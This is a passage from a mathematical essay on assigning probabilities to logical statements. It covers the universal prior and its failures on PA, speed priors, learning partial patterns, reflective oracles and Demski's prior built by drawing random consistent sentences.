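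The universal prior is far from respecting logic. Call a string of n bits consistent if some complete extension of PA agrees with all of them. The prior's total weight on consistent strings falls to 0 as n grows, and a program can compute a bound on how fast it falls. Bienvenu and Porter prove this in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) and trace the proof to earlier work by Leonid Levin and Frank Stephan.

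To push the weight below 1/1024, the proof uses a program d and 2,048 sentences of the form "d outputs 1 on input x". The program d works as follows:

1. It adds up the prior's weight on strings that agree with its own outputs so far, and waits until the running total reaches 1/1024.
2. It picks an input it has not yet answered and checks whether more of this weight lies on strings with a 1 or with a 0 at that sentence's position.
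3. It outputs the less favored bit and returns to step 1.

PA proves every correct calculation, so with each output of d, at least half of the weight in question, or 1/2048 of the total, becomes inconsistent with PA. The prior's total weight is 1, so d can produce at most 2,048 outputs and never runs out of inputs. Eventually it waits forever, so the weight on strings agreeing with all its outputs stays below 1/1024.

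Conditioning the unrescaled prior on finitely many proved bits divides every weight by the same positive number. The weight on lists of answers consistent with PA therefore still falls to 0 as the lists get longer, however many proofs the search has found.

The probability need not fall steeply, however. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes a random procedure for producing a consistent string of about n bits. The procedure guesses the number of consistent strings, rounded up to a power of 2. It then runs a proof search, striking out contradictory strings as it finds them, until no more than the guessed number remain, and picks one of those at random. If the guess was right, more than half of the remaining strings are consistent. There are only about n powers of 2 to guess from. The scale of n must also be guessed, which brings the chance of success to at least 1/(n log² n), up to a constant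 factor. For n = 1,000 that is roughly one in 100,000, whereas tossing a fair coin for every bit would get 1,000 settled sentences right with probability 2^-1000.

### Consequences that arrive out of order

Demski also objected that logical consequences are not proved in numerical order. Under the universal prior, a program has to print bit 7 before bit 8, but sentence 8 may have a three-line proof while sentence 7 has a proof of a million lines, or none at all. The program must either guess bit 7 or wait for a proof or disproof of sentence 7, in which case it may never print another bit.

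To remove this restriction, Demski considers programs that print pairs consisting of a location and a bit, in any order. The pair (40, 1) sets bit 40 to 1. A program may later print (40, 0) as well, so the definition needs a rule for conflicts, and different rules give different priors:

- M′₁ uses the earliest pair for each location.
- M′₂ throws the program out once it prints conflicting pairs.
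- M′₃ uses the latest pair for each location. If a program keeps changing a bit forever, it contributes nothing at that location.

Two sample programs show the difference.

| Pairs printed | M′₁ | M′₂ | M′₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1), (40, 1), (40, 0), then nothing | bit 7 is 1, bit 40 is 1 | program discarded | bit 7 is 1, bit 40 is 0 |
| (7, 1), then (40, 1) and (40, 0) in turn forever | bit 7 is 1, bit 40 is 1 | program discarded | bit 7 is 1, bit 40 not set |

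Demski ranks them M ≤ M′₁ ≤ M′₂ ≤ M′₃, where M is the ordinary universal prior. Here ≤ means that the prior on the right gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the weight the prior on the left gives it, so reaching the same conclusion from the prior on the right takes at most a constant amount of extra evidence. The proof shows that programs for each prior can imitate those for the one before it. For M ≤ M′₁, a program can print its pairs in numerical order. For M′₁ ≤ M′₂, a wrapper can suppress any pair for a location already set. For M′₂ ≤ M′₃, a program that detects a conflict in its own output can go on printing conflicting pairs for every location, which cancels all its contributions. Demski conjectures, but does not prove, that each inequality is strict.

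M′₃ is so general that no program can approximate it, even in the limit. Demski takes this result from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on machines that may revise their output. In Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the underlying obstacle is that no procedure can determine in general whether such a machine's output will ever settle, even if the procedure may revise its answer any finite number of times.

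M′₂ seems the best match for logic. A program that derives consequences from inconsistent axioms will eventually print conflicting bits for the same location, such as (40, 1) and (40, 0), and the rule then removes the program. But none of these rules links one location to another, so a program can set the bits for φ and ¬φ both to 1 without any conflict. Demski therefore treats all three as priors for predicting sequences. He builds his own logical prior instead by drawing random sentences and rejecting those that contradict earlier ones.

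Printing pairs also brings back logical omniscience. One short program searches PA's proofs forever and prints (N, 1) or (N, 0) whenever it settles sentence N. No proof can contradict it, so its share of the weight under any of the three priors does not shrink as evidence comes in, while programs that print wrong answers drop out. The exact probabilities then lean towards those that someone who had read every proof would assign. On the ordinary machine, which prints in a fixed order, the program has to cut off its search at some point.

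### A short program that takes over

Wei Dai, commenting on Slepnev's post, described what happens when the search does stop. Consider a program that does the following:

1. It searches all proofs in PA up to length 10^100.
2. For each N in turn, it prints 1 if the search found a proof of sentence N, 0 if it found a refutation, and the result of a coin toss if it found neither.

This program is short because it needs only a proof checker, a loop and the number 10^100, which takes a few symbols to write. No real computer could finish running it, but the universal prior weights programs only by their length.

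Suppose it takes 500 bits to write a program that runs the proof procedure and tosses a coin only for sentences the procedure has not yet settled. A 10-bit program that tosses a coin for every sentence starts with 2^490 times as much weight. Each sentence the procedure settles halves the shorter program's weight and leaves the longer program's unchanged. The weights are equal after 490 settled sentences, and after 600 the longer program has 2^110 times as much weight as the shorter one.

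Updating on the evidence never improves those coin tosses, for the same reason. A program 50 bits longer could replace them with a sensible rule for remote digits of π, printing a 1 for "the digit is a 7" with probability 0.1. The extra length divides its weight by 2^50. The rule could make up for this only by predicting sentences that the procedure has settled better than a fair coin does, but all of those sentences have proofs shorter than 10^100, so the program answers them by searching and never uses the rule. The simpler program therefore keeps its greater weight, and a ticket on the 10^100th digit still costs 50 cents.

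Versions of the program with other limits, such as 10^1000, are almost as short and fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a theorem's shortest proof is longer than 10^100 symbols, and versions whose limit is high enough to find it have 60% of the weight. If those versions assign the theorem probability 1 and the rest assign it 0.5, its overall probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This probability depends on which enormous numbers have short descriptions, not on what the theorem is about.

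Dai found it hard to think of another program this short that would do as well on these bits without being a variation of this one, and he called the result useless "both conceptually and for practical purposes". He also considered training the prior on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead, but thought that this might just pick out that person from the space of all programs. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* had made a related point in 2015, that Solomonoff's method ends up identifying a slow program when given data from it.

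The objection is convincing, and Slepnev accepted that most of the weight would probably go to slow programs. He suggested replacing the universal prior with one that gives more weight to fast programs.

### Charging for running time

The idea of penalizing programs for running time comes from Levin's work on search problems, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first appeared in 1984) defines the difficulty of producing an object as the minimum of program length plus the logarithm of running time, over all programs that produce it. Trying candidates in order of increasing difficulty solves any search problem as fast as the best algorithm for it, up to a constant factor.

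Schmidhuber adapts this search into a scheme that runs in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ up to i gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. A program of length ℓ that needs t steps first finishes in phase ℓ + ⌈log₂ t⌉. The search up to that point takes at most about 2^(ℓ+1) times as long as running that program alone. This factor does not depend on the length of the output, but it exceeds 10^150 for a 500-bit program.

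Schmidhuber's speed prior is the distribution over outputs of a related random procedure:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, allow 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss a coin to supply the bit and halve the time allowed.
3. Stop when the time runs out.

Twice the running time is half as likely, so slow programs contribute little. The prior is also computable, unlike the universal prior.

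Each bit of a program costs a coin toss and also half the time, so this version in effect charges for length twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program of length ℓ with running time t contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. They propose a variant in which it contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t, so its cost in bits is

length + log₂ time.

Slepnev had this formula in mind. Charlie Steiner had warned that a prior based on speed alone would favor a lookup table, a program that stores the answers. A table for N statements takes about N bits and N steps. A general prover's length hardly grows with N, but its running time grows faster than any computable function. Steiner concluded that under most ways of combining the penalties for length and running time, the prior would eventually favor the table over brute-force search.

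Suppose there are 1,000 statements, each of which PA proves or refutes. The table takes 1,000 bits and about 1,000 steps, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. The prover takes 500 bits and tries every string up to the length of the longest proof it needs. One search serves all the statements. If trying a string took one step, proofs of up to 200 bits would take about 2^200 steps and proofs of up to 600 bits about 2^600. (Allowing 1,000 steps per string would add only 10 bits to the cost.)

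| What the prior charges for | Table | Prover, proofs up to 200 bits | Prover, proofs up to 600 bits | Table wins when proofs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | never |
| log₂ time only | 10 | 200 | 600 | 10 bits |
| Length + log₂ time | 1,010 | 700 | 1,100 | 510 bits |
| Twice length + log₂ time | 2,010 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,010 bits |

Under Filan and colleagues' variant, the prover has 2^310 times the table's weight when the proofs have up to 200 bits, but the table has 2^90 times the prover's weight when they have up to 600 bits. The two weights are equal at 510 bits. Schmidhuber's original prior penalizes the table's length twice, so the prover still has more weight at 600 bits, and the two are equal only at 1,010.

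If the table has most of the posterior weight, the 1,001st statement gets a probability of about 1/2. The table holds no information about that statement, and a table that continues with a 1 is as long as one that continues with a 0.

With Slepnev's own evidence, however, the prover would have lower complexity than the table. The number of theorems with proofs of up to ℓ bits grows exponentially in ℓ, because every sentence φ yields a theorem "φ or not φ" whose proof is only a few times as long as φ. If proofs of up to 600 bits settled even 2^50 sentences, a table would need 2^50 bits, while the prover's complexity would stay at about 1,100.

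The prover's prices are not much better. Suppose the evidence consists of every statement with a proof of at most 600 bits, and consider only provers that differ in their search limits. Raising the limit by one bit doubles the running time and so halves the weight. Provers that stop at 600 bits then have half of the total weight, those that stop at 601 have a quarter, and so on. If a theorem's shortest proof has 601 bits, half of the weight is on provers that find it and half on provers that toss a coin, so the price is 75 cents. At 610 bits, the price is about 50.05 cents. The penalty on running time gets rid of the search up to 10^100, but the price of a hard statement is still close to 50 cents.

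Better probabilities would have to come from programs that neither store answers nor search blindly. After being reminded that the speed prior penalizes programs by the logarithm of their running time, Steiner thought it might allow for plenty of such programs.

### What is proved about speed priors

Filan and colleagues prove the first error bounds for speed priors. The easiest case is a sequence that a program p prints in polynomial time. The predictor guesses the more probable value for each bit, then sees the correct one. If p has length ℓ and prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, their prior gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ)/f(n). When a guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. The predictor therefore makes at most ℓ + log₂ f(n) errors in the first n bits. For a 500-bit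 program that takes n² steps, it makes at most 540 errors in the first million bits.

They also prove a bound for random sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The expected loss over n bits exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most a constant multiple of √(n log n), and by much less if the sequence is nearly deterministic. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they prove the logarithmic bound for deterministic sequences, but whether a similar bound holds for random ones is open. They suspect not, because that prior penalizes length twice, which roughly squares the probability of a typical random string.

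These priors take a long time to compute. Filan and colleagues approximate the probability of an n-bit string in time exponential in n for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential for their own. No polynomial-time method exists for either, because Putnam's construction would turn it into a sequence that takes only polynomial time to print but that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The predictor should make few errors on such a sequence. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the probabilities of time-bounded universal distributions can be computed efficiently, roughly speaking, only if there are no one-way functions, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The paper avoids this problem by drawing approximate samples from such a distribution without computing its probabilities.

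None of these error bounds covers Slepnev's sequence, because they assume that the bits arrive in order and that their source is computable in polynomial time. A proof search settles sentences out of order, and no program, however slow, can print the right bit for every sentence that PA settles.

A prior that penalizes running time can still give the right probabilities on a narrower list of statements. Let the nth statement be "the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7", and suppose the answers are revealed in order. A program that computes the digits needs at least about 10^n steps to reach the nth answer, which carries a penalty of about 3.3n bits. A program that assigns probability 0.1 to each statement loses about 0.47 bits per statement on average, if a tenth of the digits are 7s. After 100 statements, the penalties are about 332 bits for the first program and 47 for the second, ignoring program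 length. The speed prior therefore favors the second program and assigns the next statement a probability of about 0.1, unless some other fast program finds a pattern in the digits. The universal prior, which ignores running time, would favor the program that computes π.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* examines a method that uses a fixed time limit instead of a penalty on running time, and this method also has trouble with logically linked statements. To predict bit k, it draws random programs, favoring short ones, until it finds one that reproduces the bits known so far, and it lets that program run for about k² steps. The test case uses a function f whose value f(n) is 0 or 1 and takes 2^n steps to compute. No faster program can distinguish its values from tosses of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. Bit k of the sequence is f(k) when k is even and combines two values of f when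 k is odd. For example, bit 7 is 1 if exactly one of f(7) and f(1000) is 1.

A program cannot compute f(7) or f(1000) within 49 steps, so bit 7 should have probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Bit 1000 is f(1000), which would take 2^1000 steps to compute, so its probability should be 1/3.

By bit 1000, a program has a million steps, enough to compute f(7) and look up its own earlier answer for bit 7. If f(7) is 0, bits 7 and 1000 must be equal, so a program that gives them different answers is certain to be wrong about one of them. The programs most likely to get every bit right therefore repeat their earlier answer, which was 1 with probability 4/9. If f(7) is 1, they reverse it and answer 1 with probability 5/9. So at every power of ten, the method assigns a probability of 4/9 or 5/9, but the correct probability is 1/3.

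The method fails because it scores each program on its whole list of answers, so an early guess made in ignorance distorts a later one. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* argues this without fully proving it, and suggests that the same failure affects every method that samples programs by their complexity and number of correct answers.

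## Learning a pattern that covers only some statements

Every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" is a theorem, but nobody has a comparable rule for remote digits of π, and no program prints the right bit for every sentence that PA settles. A prior over the bits therefore cannot learn mathematics as a whole. The most we can ask is that it learn each rule on the statements the rule covers, however irregular the other bits are. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below put statements that follow a rule at even positions and all others at odd positions.

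In his 2018 post, Slepnev assumed that the universal prior passes this test. He wrote that if the even bits are all 1 and the odd bits are hard to predict, the prior quickly assigns very high probability to all future even bits being 1. Kosoy, whose objection led to the retraction, knew of only one relevant result, a 2011 theorem that proves much less than Slepnev had claimed. Slepnev replied that he had relied on an idea that seemed obvious, that if a hypothesis starts with positive probability and the data keep matching it, its probability should rise to 1. The idea is false, and he gave a counterexample himself.

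### A mixture that never learns

Slepnev's counterexample is a prior that puts half its weight on each of two hypotheses. Under hypothesis E, the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under hypothesis O, the odd bits are all 0 and the even bits are fair coin tosses. Every bit of the actual sequence is 0.

| Next bit | Weight of E | Weight of O | Probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
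| 1st | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 |
| 2nd | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 4th | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each odd bit doubles O's weight relative to E's, and each even bit doubles E's relative to O's. These changes keep cancelling, so the next even bit always has probability 2/3 of being a 0, even after a million zeros. The probability of "All even bits are 0" starts at 1/2 and never rises above that, even though the data never contradict the statement.

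The universal prior avoids this particular failure because it also contains a short program that prints only zeros. Suppose this program starts with a millionth of the weight. Every pair of zeros halves the weight of E and O, so the program's weight matches theirs after about 20 pairs and is a thousand times theirs after 30. Slepnev said he would be surprised if computable hypotheses could cause a similar failure in the universal prior, but he looked for a proof for a few hours and did not find one.

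### Earning trust on the hard bits

Scott Garrabrant, replying to Slepnev, argued that if the universal prior does learn partial patterns, it does so because of the hypotheses it contains, not because of the Bayesian way it combines them. Suppose every even bit is 1, the odd bits are uncomputable, and the prior is given an extra hypothesis H that predicts every odd bit correctly. H gains weight on the odd bits and can then "spend that trust" by giving the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0.

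A modest hypothesis predicts a 1 at every even position and assigns probability 1/2 to each bit value at every odd one. Four odd bits raise H's weight relative to this hypothesis by a factor of 16. One bad prediction at an even position lowers it by a factor of 10, because H gave the actual bit a probability of only 0.1. H can therefore make a bad prediction at every fourth even position and still gain a factor of 1.6 over every four pairs of positions. Once H has nearly all the weight, the mixture makes the same bad predictions forever.

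A patched version of H, which copies H at the odd positions and predicts a 1 at the even ones, fixes the problem. Each time H makes a mistake, the patched version's weight relative to H grows by a factor of 10. If the patch adds 50 bits to the description, the patched version overtakes H after 16 mistakes. H is therefore not a lasting problem for a prior that also contains the patched version, and this is what Garrabrant meant by closure properties of the class of hypotheses. This argument does not yet prove that the universal prior learns the pattern, because infinitely many hypotheses might take turns having the most weight, each making only a few mistakes during its turn.

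Slepnev replied that this objection applies to Bayesian prediction in general. For any prior P, there is a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones P makes less likely. Suppose a hypothesis H predicts the odd bits exactly and gives each even bit a 1/2 chance of being 1. In an equal mixture of P and H, each odd bit at least doubles H's weight relative to P's, and each even bit at most halves it. H therefore has at least two thirds of the weight before every even bit, so the mixture never gives a 1 there a probability above 2/3, even if P alone would learn that the even bits are all 1.

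Garrabrant accepted the point with a restriction: the complaint applies only where the prior gives the real world probability 0. That restriction offers little comfort here. The universal prior's weight on lists of answers consistent with PA falls to 0 as the lists grow, so mathematics is exactly such a case. (Logical induction, which combines its hypotheses differently, keeps its guarantees on partial patterns even when someone adds uncomputable hypotheses.)

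### The weight that goes missing

Kosoy's 2011 theorem comes from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They consider sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, a pattern they expect any child to pick up. Their practical motive was classification. A program that learns to read handwriting receives an image, then its label, then another image. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the images.

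They found that the universal prior in its plain form, the semimeasure, can fail on repeated bits. The failure comes from programs that stop printing. The construction of a string with many such programs behind it goes as follows, for n = 20:

1. Start with the empty string and keep running totals of the prior's weight.
2. When the total for the current string followed by some bit passes 2^-20, add the opposite bit to the string.
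3. Repeat.

Each addition excludes programs with a combined weight of more than 2^-20, so the string stops growing after at most 2^20 additions. After that, the programs that print a further bit have a combined weight of at most 2^-19. But a short program can carry out these steps, printing the string as it grows and then waiting forever. Apart from fixed instructions, it needs only the number n, here 20, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so its weight is about 1/n², or 1/400. Ignoring a constant factor for the instructions, programs that will ever print another bit have less than a thousandth of the total weight of the programs that print this string. Increasing n makes this share arbitrarily small.

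Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for larger and larger n and then write every bit twice, so that the sequence obeys the repetition rule. A program that doubles another program's output can wait to print the second copy of a bit until the other program prints its next one. If the other program never prints another bit, the doubling program stalls just before an even position. At infinitely many even positions, stalled programs hold at least a fixed share of the weight, so the correct bit's probability is below 1 by at least that share. The missing weight does not go to the wrong bit, however, and the correct bit's probability never falls below a certain positive constant.

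Normalizing the prior, which means rescaling the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, removes the problem. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized prior gives the correct bit a probability tending to 1 at the positions covered by any computable deterministic rule, whatever the other bits are. They remark that earlier results in the field did not depend on normalization.

The proof considers the programs that output the wrong bit. Each one breaks the rule at a definite position, and because the rule is computable, a machine can detect the break and cut the output off there. The truncated program behaves like one that prints a finite string and halts. Among all programs whose output begins with the first n bits of an infinite sequence, those that print exactly those bits and halt have a share of the weight that tends to zero as n grows. The wrong bit's share therefore tends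 to zero too.

Requiring the rule to be computable is a real restriction for someone betting on theorems. After every history that actually occurs, the rule must decide whether to predict a 0, predict a 1 or abstain. "Predict a 1 for every sentence of the form φ or not φ" meets this requirement, but "predict a 1 for every theorem of PA" does not, because on an undecidable sentence the rule would search forever for a proof and never abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for rules of that kind, but they left the question open.

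### How much the prior loses on the way

The 2011 proof rests on an inequality that four other mathematicians had proved but not published. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give a new proof that also shows how fast the prior learns. If the whole sequence is computable and has a k-bit description, the probabilities the prior gives to wrong bits add up to at most about k ln 2, or 347 for a 500-bit description. If a pattern covers only some bits, the total over those bits can be infinite. Even for the rule "every even bit is 0", some choices of the odd bits make this total grow without limit, though very slowly.

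The sum is finite if each error is squared, or raised to any other fixed power above 1, before adding. But the upper bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule, so for a 500-bit rule it exceeds 10^150. They do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

The prior comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the correct value of the next even-position bit. But because its errors have an infinite sum, the product of its probabilities for the correct values of all future even bits, given the odd bits as they arrive, is 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare this to someone who never worries about tomorrow's sunrise but is certain that the sun will one day fail to rise. When every bit in the sequence is 0, by contrast, the probability that the zeros continue forever tends to 1.

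Sequences that cause this are uncomputable, and a computable random process produces one with probability 0, which is enough to dismiss the problem for most data. The answers to a list of all PA's sentences are also uncomputable, so this argument does not fully rule the problem out here, but there is no sign that hard mathematical statements come in an order that would cause it.

The bound of about k ln 2 holds again if the programs in the mixture receive the odd bits as input and predict only the even ones. This suits the handwriting example, where we know which bits are labels, but a mathematician usually does not know in advance which statements will follow a rule.

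### Reflective oracles

The universal prior's predictions can only be approximated, so no hypothesis in the mixture can copy them exactly. This rules out a much simpler proof, which would compare the prior with a patched version that follows the rule at even positions and copies the prior's predictions at odd ones. The two would agree at every odd position, so the irregular bits would cancel. Giving every program an oracle that supplies the prior's predictions does not help, because the mixture over these more powerful programs makes new predictions that they again cannot compute exactly.

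A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine T, given a history of bits, prints a 1 next with probability greater than a fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes.

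The random answers prevent a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because always answering yes would make that probability 0 and always answering no would make it 1. The oracle must therefore answer yes half the time, which makes the probability exactly 1/2, the borderline case where random answers are allowed. If the query were about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7.

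Some machines can run forever without printing anything. The oracle assigns the probability of not halting to the outputs 1 and 0. If T prints a 1 with probability 0.5, prints a 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never halts, the oracle may set its probability of a 1 to any fixed number from 0.5 to 0.7. Every machine then defines probabilities that add up to 1, so they don't need to be rescaled.

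Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved in *Reflective Oracles* that such oracles exist. No program can compute one, but according to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, at least one is approximable. They also show that a reflective oracle cannot be used to decide which programs halt, because it may answer at random, which removes too much information. The bettor loses little in principle by moving to reflective oracles, because the ordinary universal prior was already at best approximable.

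*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to build a universal predictor that is one of the machines it predicts. The predictor gives every string at least as much probability as a mixture of all the machines, weighted by length as in the universal prior. Because the predictor is one of the machines it predicts, two such predictors can model each other.

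### A hypothesis that copies the predictor

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship project with Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar as mentors, carries out the simple proof for this predictor:

1. Take a computable rule with a description of k bits.
2. Define a comparison hypothesis. Where the rule makes a prediction, the hypothesis gives that bit probability 1. Everywhere else it copies the predictor's probabilities.
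3. A machine with the oracle can compute those probabilities, so the comparison hypothesis is one of the machines in the mixture. Its description has about k + c bits, where c is the same for every rule.
4. The predictor therefore gives any string at least 2^-(k+c) times the probability that the comparison hypothesis gives it.
5. Divide one probability by the other. The positions where the rule abstains cancel out. What is left is the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct bits at the positions the rule covers, and this product is at least 2^-(k+c).

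Suppose k + c is 100. The predictor can give a correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times. Its errors add up to at most 69. The bound holds however an adversary chooses the bits that the rule does not cover. It also rules out the sunrise problem, because if a product stays above 2^-100 forever, its later factors must multiply to nearly 1.

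Garrabrant said the argument would have to rely on this closure. A machine that predicts the odd bits well can still gain weight and make bad predictions at even positions, but the comparison hypothesis uses the machine's good predictions, through the predictor, and leaves out the bad ones. This holds even if many machines take turns, because the comparison is with the predictor as a whole.

The rule may also give a probability, or a range such as 0.05 to 0.15, instead of a bit. The comparison hypothesis then moves the predictor's probability to the nearest value in the range. Kusum shows that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the expected sum of the squared distances between prediction and range is at most (k + c) ln 2 / 2. If k + c is 100 bits, the predictor is expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,470 times. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether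 their theorem extends to random patterns. Kusum shows that it does for the reflective predictor, but the question is still open for the ordinary prior.

Like the universal prior, the reflective predictor eventually assigns each statement about a digit of π a probability near 1 or near 0. The result does not apply to these statements, because it concerns bits that really do have a probability of about 0.1 given everything before them.

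### Relations between statements settled out of order

All of these theorems are about predicting the next bit after seeing every earlier one. Kosoy's objection to Slepnev was partly about this restriction. Suppose some computable rule makes bit i always equal to bit j. The 2011 theorem implies that the prior will learn to predict the later bit once the earlier one is known. It does not imply that the prior gives the two bits the same probability before either is known, which a bettor with tickets on both would need.

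Kusum's appendix partly addresses this by extending the result to rules about the next m bits together, for any fixed m. For example, if each sentence φ comes just before its negation, the rule "exactly one of the next two bits is a 1" has a short description, and the predictor's probabilities for φ and ¬φ eventually add up to nearly 1 before either is settled. The bound on the expected sum of squared errors grows a little faster than m. If the description and the constant total 100 bits, the bound is about 70 for m = 2 and 38,000 for m = 1,000.

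No fixed m is enough for logic. The rule that B follows from A and "A implies B" connects each B with infinitely many other sentences, and only finitely many of them are within m places of B.

One could instead list the sentences in the order in which a proof search settles them, writing each sentence before its answer. Both the normalized prior and the reflective predictor will then learn the rule "if A and 'A implies B' are already on the list as theorems, predict a 1 for B", because it is a computable rule about the next answer. But this gives a probability only for the sentence that the search is about to settle. A bettor wants probabilities for sentences that the search will not reach for a very long time, and the theorems about these predictors give no guarantee for those sentences.

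Delay also makes the method of proof fail. In 2015 *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* tried much the same patching argument on its time-limited predictor. The argument takes a program that gives poor probabilities on one class of statements, replaces those probabilities with good ones, and leaves the program's other answers alone. With delay, the patched program does not necessarily do better than the original, because an early guess can distort a later answer. Kusum's argument avoids this problem because every earlier bit is known before the next prediction.

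*Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty* isolates the effect of late answers. A predictor must give probabilities for a sequence of bits while seeing only a much earlier part of it. Its loss on each bit is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. It fails if the difference between its total loss and some adviser's grows to infinity. Suppose one adviser always assigns probability 2/3 to a 1, and another always assigns 1/3. The first ten answers favor 2/3, so the predictor uses 2/3 for the next 990 bits before it sees any more answers. If only a third of those bits are 1s, its loss on them is 330 higher than the second adviser's. If the predictor instead saw each answer before predicting the next bit, it could use an equal mixture of the two advisers, and its total loss would never exceed either adviser's by more than 1.

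The post conjectured that no algorithm can keep up with even these two advisers. The discussion below it refuted this with an algorithm that can, and extended the algorithm to any countable list of advisers whose predictions never change. The discussion also showed how to defeat every algorithm with two advisers whose predictions do change. For the nth bit, one predicts 1/2 − 1/(n + 3) and the other predicts 1/2 + 1/(n + 3). An adversary who chooses the bits can penalize the algorithm for any prediction outside the narrow gap between them, and can use the delay to make one adviser's lead over the algorithm grow without limit. A method for assigning probabilities to statements long before their proofs arrive therefore has to meet some weaker standard than matching every adviser's total score.

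## Building a random consistent theory sentence by sentence

A prior over bit strings treats "φ" and "not φ" as two unrelated bits, and a proof search then has to correct them one pair at a time. Demski puts the logic into the random procedure itself:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
2. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Return to step 1, and never stop.

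The probability P(S) is the chance that this process keeps S at some point.

The draws come from a simple grammar that builds a sentence piece by piece, choosing each piece with a fixed probability. Symbols are numbered to tell them apart. Each step in writing a number either adds one of the ten digits or ends the number, and each of these eleven options has probability 1/11. The number 7 therefore has probability 1/121, and 42 has probability 1/1,331. Every sentence has a positive probability on every draw.

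Demski starts with an empty list. For bets on arithmetic, it is simplest to start with PA's axioms already on it.

### Why the probabilities are coherent

The proof depends on a fact about repeated draws. If a sentence has chance c on each draw, the probability that it has not come up after m draws is (1 − c)^m, which tends to 0. So a sentence that never conflicts with the list gets onto it sooner or later, with probability 1. The coherence rules follow:

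- A theorem never conflicts with a consistent list, so its probability is 1. A refutable sentence always does, so its probability is 0.
- Suppose the list contains φ, and φ implies ψ. Anything that contradicts ψ would also contradict φ, so the process discards it. Nothing can then keep ψ off the list, and P(φ) is at most P(ψ).
- Exactly one of φ and ¬φ gets onto the list. If φ never conflicts with the list, φ does. If φ conflicts with it at some point, the list implies ¬φ from then on, and ¬φ does.
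- Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other. If either gets onto the list, so does φ ∨ ψ. If φ ∨ ψ does, the process cannot keep both ¬φ and ¬ψ, so it keeps φ or ψ. It never keeps both, so P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The infinite list is therefore a random complete extension of the starting theory. The prior also satisfies the lower bound that Hahn requires. Any consistent sentence S can be drawn first, so P(S) is at least the probability of drawing S in a single draw.

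### A case with four sentences

Suppose the process can draw only p (with probability 1/2), ¬p (1/4), "p implies q" (1/8) and ¬q (1/8). Then P(p) is slightly less than 2/3, even though p is twice as likely as ¬p on any draw.

| First draw | Chance | Chance that p then gets onto the list | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ¬p | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| p implies q | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1/14 |
| ¬q | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1/14 |

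The total is 9/14, or about 0.643. The 4/7 is the chance that p gets onto the list if "p implies q" comes up first. Drawing "p implies q" again changes nothing, so the next draw that matters is p, ¬p or ¬q, with chances in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If it is ¬q, the list now refutes p, because p and "p implies q" together give q. So p gets onto the list only if it comes up before both ¬p and ¬q. The same reasoning applies if ¬q comes up first.

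A sentence's probability therefore depends on every set of sentences that could refute it, as well as on its length relative to its negation's.

The example also shows that learning a sentence differs from starting with it on the list. The process ends with one of three lists:

- p and "p implies q", with probability 9/28
- p and ¬q, with probability 9/28
- ¬p, "p implies q" and ¬q, with probability 10/28

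Conditioning on ¬q gives p a probability of 9/19 (about 0.47), whereas restarting the process with ¬q on the list gives 4/7 (about 0.57). Conditioning counts ¬q as evidence against p because a run that keeps p is less likely to keep ¬q as well.

### Approximating the prior

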